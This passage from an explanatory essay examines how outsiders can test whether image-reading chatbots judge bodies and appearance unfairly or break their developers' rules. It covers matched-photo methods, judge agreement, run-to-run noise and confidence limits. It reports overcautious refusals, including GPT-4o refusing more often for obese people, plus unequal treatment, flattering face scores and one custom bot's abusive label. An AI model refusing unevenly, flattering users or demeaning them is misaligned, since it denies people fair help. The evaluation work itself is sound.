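Tests of newer models cover related questions, but not clearly the same one. *Melange* (2026) uses synthetic images to measure bias in 23 models across seven categories. The models tend to score worst on fairness for age and appearance, and best for race and religion. This pattern holds across model sizes within each family. Appearance is a broader category than body size, so the scores give reason to suspect that the 2024 problem persists but don't measure it directly. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) applies the matched-picture method to newer open models,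 but changes the cultural setting instead of the body.

Earlier bias tests are hard to repeat exactly on stricter models. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which examines models including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reports high refusal rates on prompts from such tests. A model that refuses to describe anyone would get an excellent bias score because it produces no descriptions of heavier and thinner people to compare.

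The same paper proposes asking for something unrelated to the person, such as a story, and including a picture as information about the user. This closely resembles the case of the user who asks for a recipe on camera. A researcher could send the same recipe question with matched pictures of thinner and heavier users and compare how often the model suggests a salad. That would directly test OpenAI's guideline on unprompted comments, including cases where the model suggests different food without mentioning weight.

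Attractiveness also changes answers. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) compares models' decisions about original faces and beautified versions of them. On average, the distribution of answers differed significantly in 83.8% of scenarios, while chance alone would produce a significant difference in about 1% at the study's threshold. The share of individual answers that changed could be smaller than 83.8%, because even a small shift can be statistically significant in a large sample.

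Chatbots can also act on judgements about bodies by editing images. In Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), a reporter asked ChatGPT to make her look slimmer in a photo, and it did. This is a single anecdote, and no published rule clearly forbids making such an edit for an adult who asks for it. The same request from a teenager would be a better test, because OpenAI has promised extra care over body ideals for teenagers.

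### Answers that change with the wording

In the 2024 study, the wording of the question affected how differently a model treated people. On the same pictures, which varied gender and physical characteristics, the open model BakLLaVA had an average toxicity gap of 0.06 with the "Describe" prompt and 0.23 with the question asking for five keywords about characteristics. Keywords leave no room for neutral detail about clothes or surroundings, so asking for them pushes a model towards judging the person. "Sum me up in five words" may therefore be a riskier request than "what do you see?", even if the user means the same thing.

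A user's wording can also affect whether chatbots notice signs of an eating disorder. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by Mpathic that included indirect signs of disordered eating, which a user might present as dieting, discipline or fitness. The chatbots missed subtle but important clues, and generally handled these cases less well than explicit suicide risk.

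This weakens any rule that depends on noticing a problem. Anthropic tells Claude to withhold diet figures once a user shows signs of disordered eating. "I'm recovering from anorexia" will probably trigger that instruction, but "I'm being disciplined this month, what's my body fat?" may not, even though the number could do that user just as much harm. If the model answers, a stricter rule about numbers wouldn't help, because the error is in recognising the situation.

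*Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* tested ChatGPT-5.4 with written descriptions of someone with a restrictive eating disorder at a low, average or higher weight. Researchers could repeat the test with photos to see whether a model overlooks the illness in a person who doesn't look thin.

### Telling a real divergence from other explanations

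A surprising reply breaks a rule only if a rule covered it. To check, testers need to find the rule's text, its date and who has to follow it. For instance, a body rating from Claude could put the user in breach of Anthropic's usage policy without showing that the model disobeyed its instructions. If no rule covers the request, the reply shows a gap in the rules rather than disobedience, though that may be worse for users.

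Rules also change. SpecEval included OpenAI's old rule that a refusal should usually be a single sentence with a brief apology, and Claude models did badly on it because they explained themselves at length. OpenAI has since moved to safe completions, so a longer, more helpful explanation that might have failed then could be good behaviour now.

The model and the product matter just as much. Grandas and colleagues tested a May 2025 version of Claude through the API, so the system prompt that Anthropic published for its apps in September 2026 didn't apply to any of those replies. Two tests of "ChatGPT" from different months may have used different models, and a custom version also adds a developer's instructions.

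Judges can also score replies wrongly. Ahmed and colleagues found that most models scored poorly on OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm. In one case, a user asked how to resuscitate an unconscious friend while waiting for an ambulance. The models gave instructions, and the judges marked them down because the rule called for disclaimers and generic advice. The judges had a point if the rule is read literally, but the replies served its purpose of preventing harm.

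A check against human opinion gave the judges little support. Three people labelled 60 replies, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Graders who flag replies at random have an expected kappa of 0, however often they happen to agree. Between pairs of human raters, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. The researchers blame the fact that most replies were compliant, which can push kappa down even among careful raters. They also note that the model judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but on these figures that isn't saying much.

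Applied to some of the findings about appearance, these checks give mixed results:

| Finding | Rule it may seem to break | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 rated faces (Grandas and colleagues) | Anthropic's ban on ranking bodies | A gap, because the ban covers size and shape |
| GPT-5.3 gave higher scores than people did (Grandas and colleagues) | OpenAI's default against flattery | Unclear, because no user asked about their own face |
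| GPT-4o refused more often for obese people (Howard and colleagues) | OpenAI's rule against needless refusals | Real unequal treatment, but in a 2024 model |
| A custom bot called a man "subhuman" (White) | OpenAI's default against abuse | The developer's design, seen in one photo |

Outsiders often can't learn more than this from replies alone. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes behavioural evidence (what models do) from process evidence (how developers work) and finds significant gaps in what is available. Only OpenAI could say whether GPT-4o or a separate filter refused the pictures of obese people.

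### Chance

In the face study, Claude refused only when shown one of three faces. It saw each of these faces six times, refusing 10 of the 18 requests and giving a rating in the other eight. Someone who tried one of these photos once could have concluded either that Claude rates faces or that it doesn't.

Scores vary as well. The reliability figures for the four models give the share of variation in single scores that comes from real differences between faces instead of differences between runs. For Grok it was 0.32, so about two-thirds of the variation was noise. If a single run has reliability *r*, the average of *k* runs has reliability

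$$R_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

The researchers needed 6 runs from Claude and 41 from Grok to reach 0.95. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*, ChatGPT rated 40 faces twice. The two sets of ratings had a consistency of 0.64, compared with 0.74 for people who repeated the task.

Averaging repeated answers reduces only the random part of an error. In *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 each assessed 153 burn photos five times. The five answers for a typical photo spanned 5 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. Averaging them reduced the error by only 0.24 to 2.22 points, because most of it was systematic. Averaging five body fat estimates from a user's photo may likewise give a steadier number that is still wrong.

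Refusals can be random too. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) reports a test in which researchers sent models the same image and editing request five times. Gemini refused less often than GPT, and its decisions were more consistent. But five runs are too few to show that a model always behaves the same way. A model that refuses a request 20% of the time will answer all five times in about a third of such tests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

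### What 50 clean runs can show

Suppose someone sends a chatbot 50 photos from accounts registered to teenagers, asks for a score out of ten each time, and never gets one. The true violation rate could still be above zero. If the model violates the rule with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

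$$(1-p)^{50}=0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058.$$

So the true violation rate could still be as high as about 6%. A model that gave a score to one teenager in 50 would pass the test 36% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester would need about 300 attempts without a violation.

Testers also have to vary the photos and the wording of the requests to cover the cases that matter. A model tested 50 times on one photo might respond differently to a photo of a heavier person or someone in a swimsuit. Using 50 different photos but always asking the same polite question doesn't show how the model would respond to a teenager who begs for an answer.

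SpecEval's 20 prompts per statement give even less certainty. A model that passed all 20 could still fail about 14% of similar prompts. The overall scores are much more certain than the score for any single rule because they rest on hundreds of prompts.

The same arithmetic applies to any refusal rate a developer publishes without a sample size, including the 100% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4V. A rate of 98% might mean one failure in 50 prompts or 100 failures in 5,000. The true failure rate could be as high as about 9% in the first case, but only about 2.3% in the second.

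Missing sample sizes also make it hard to compare models. On adversarial requests for ungrounded inferences about people in images, o3 scored 0.92 and o4-mini scored 0.81. A gap that large would almost certainly be real if each model had been tested on 500 prompts, but with 50 prompts each, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.
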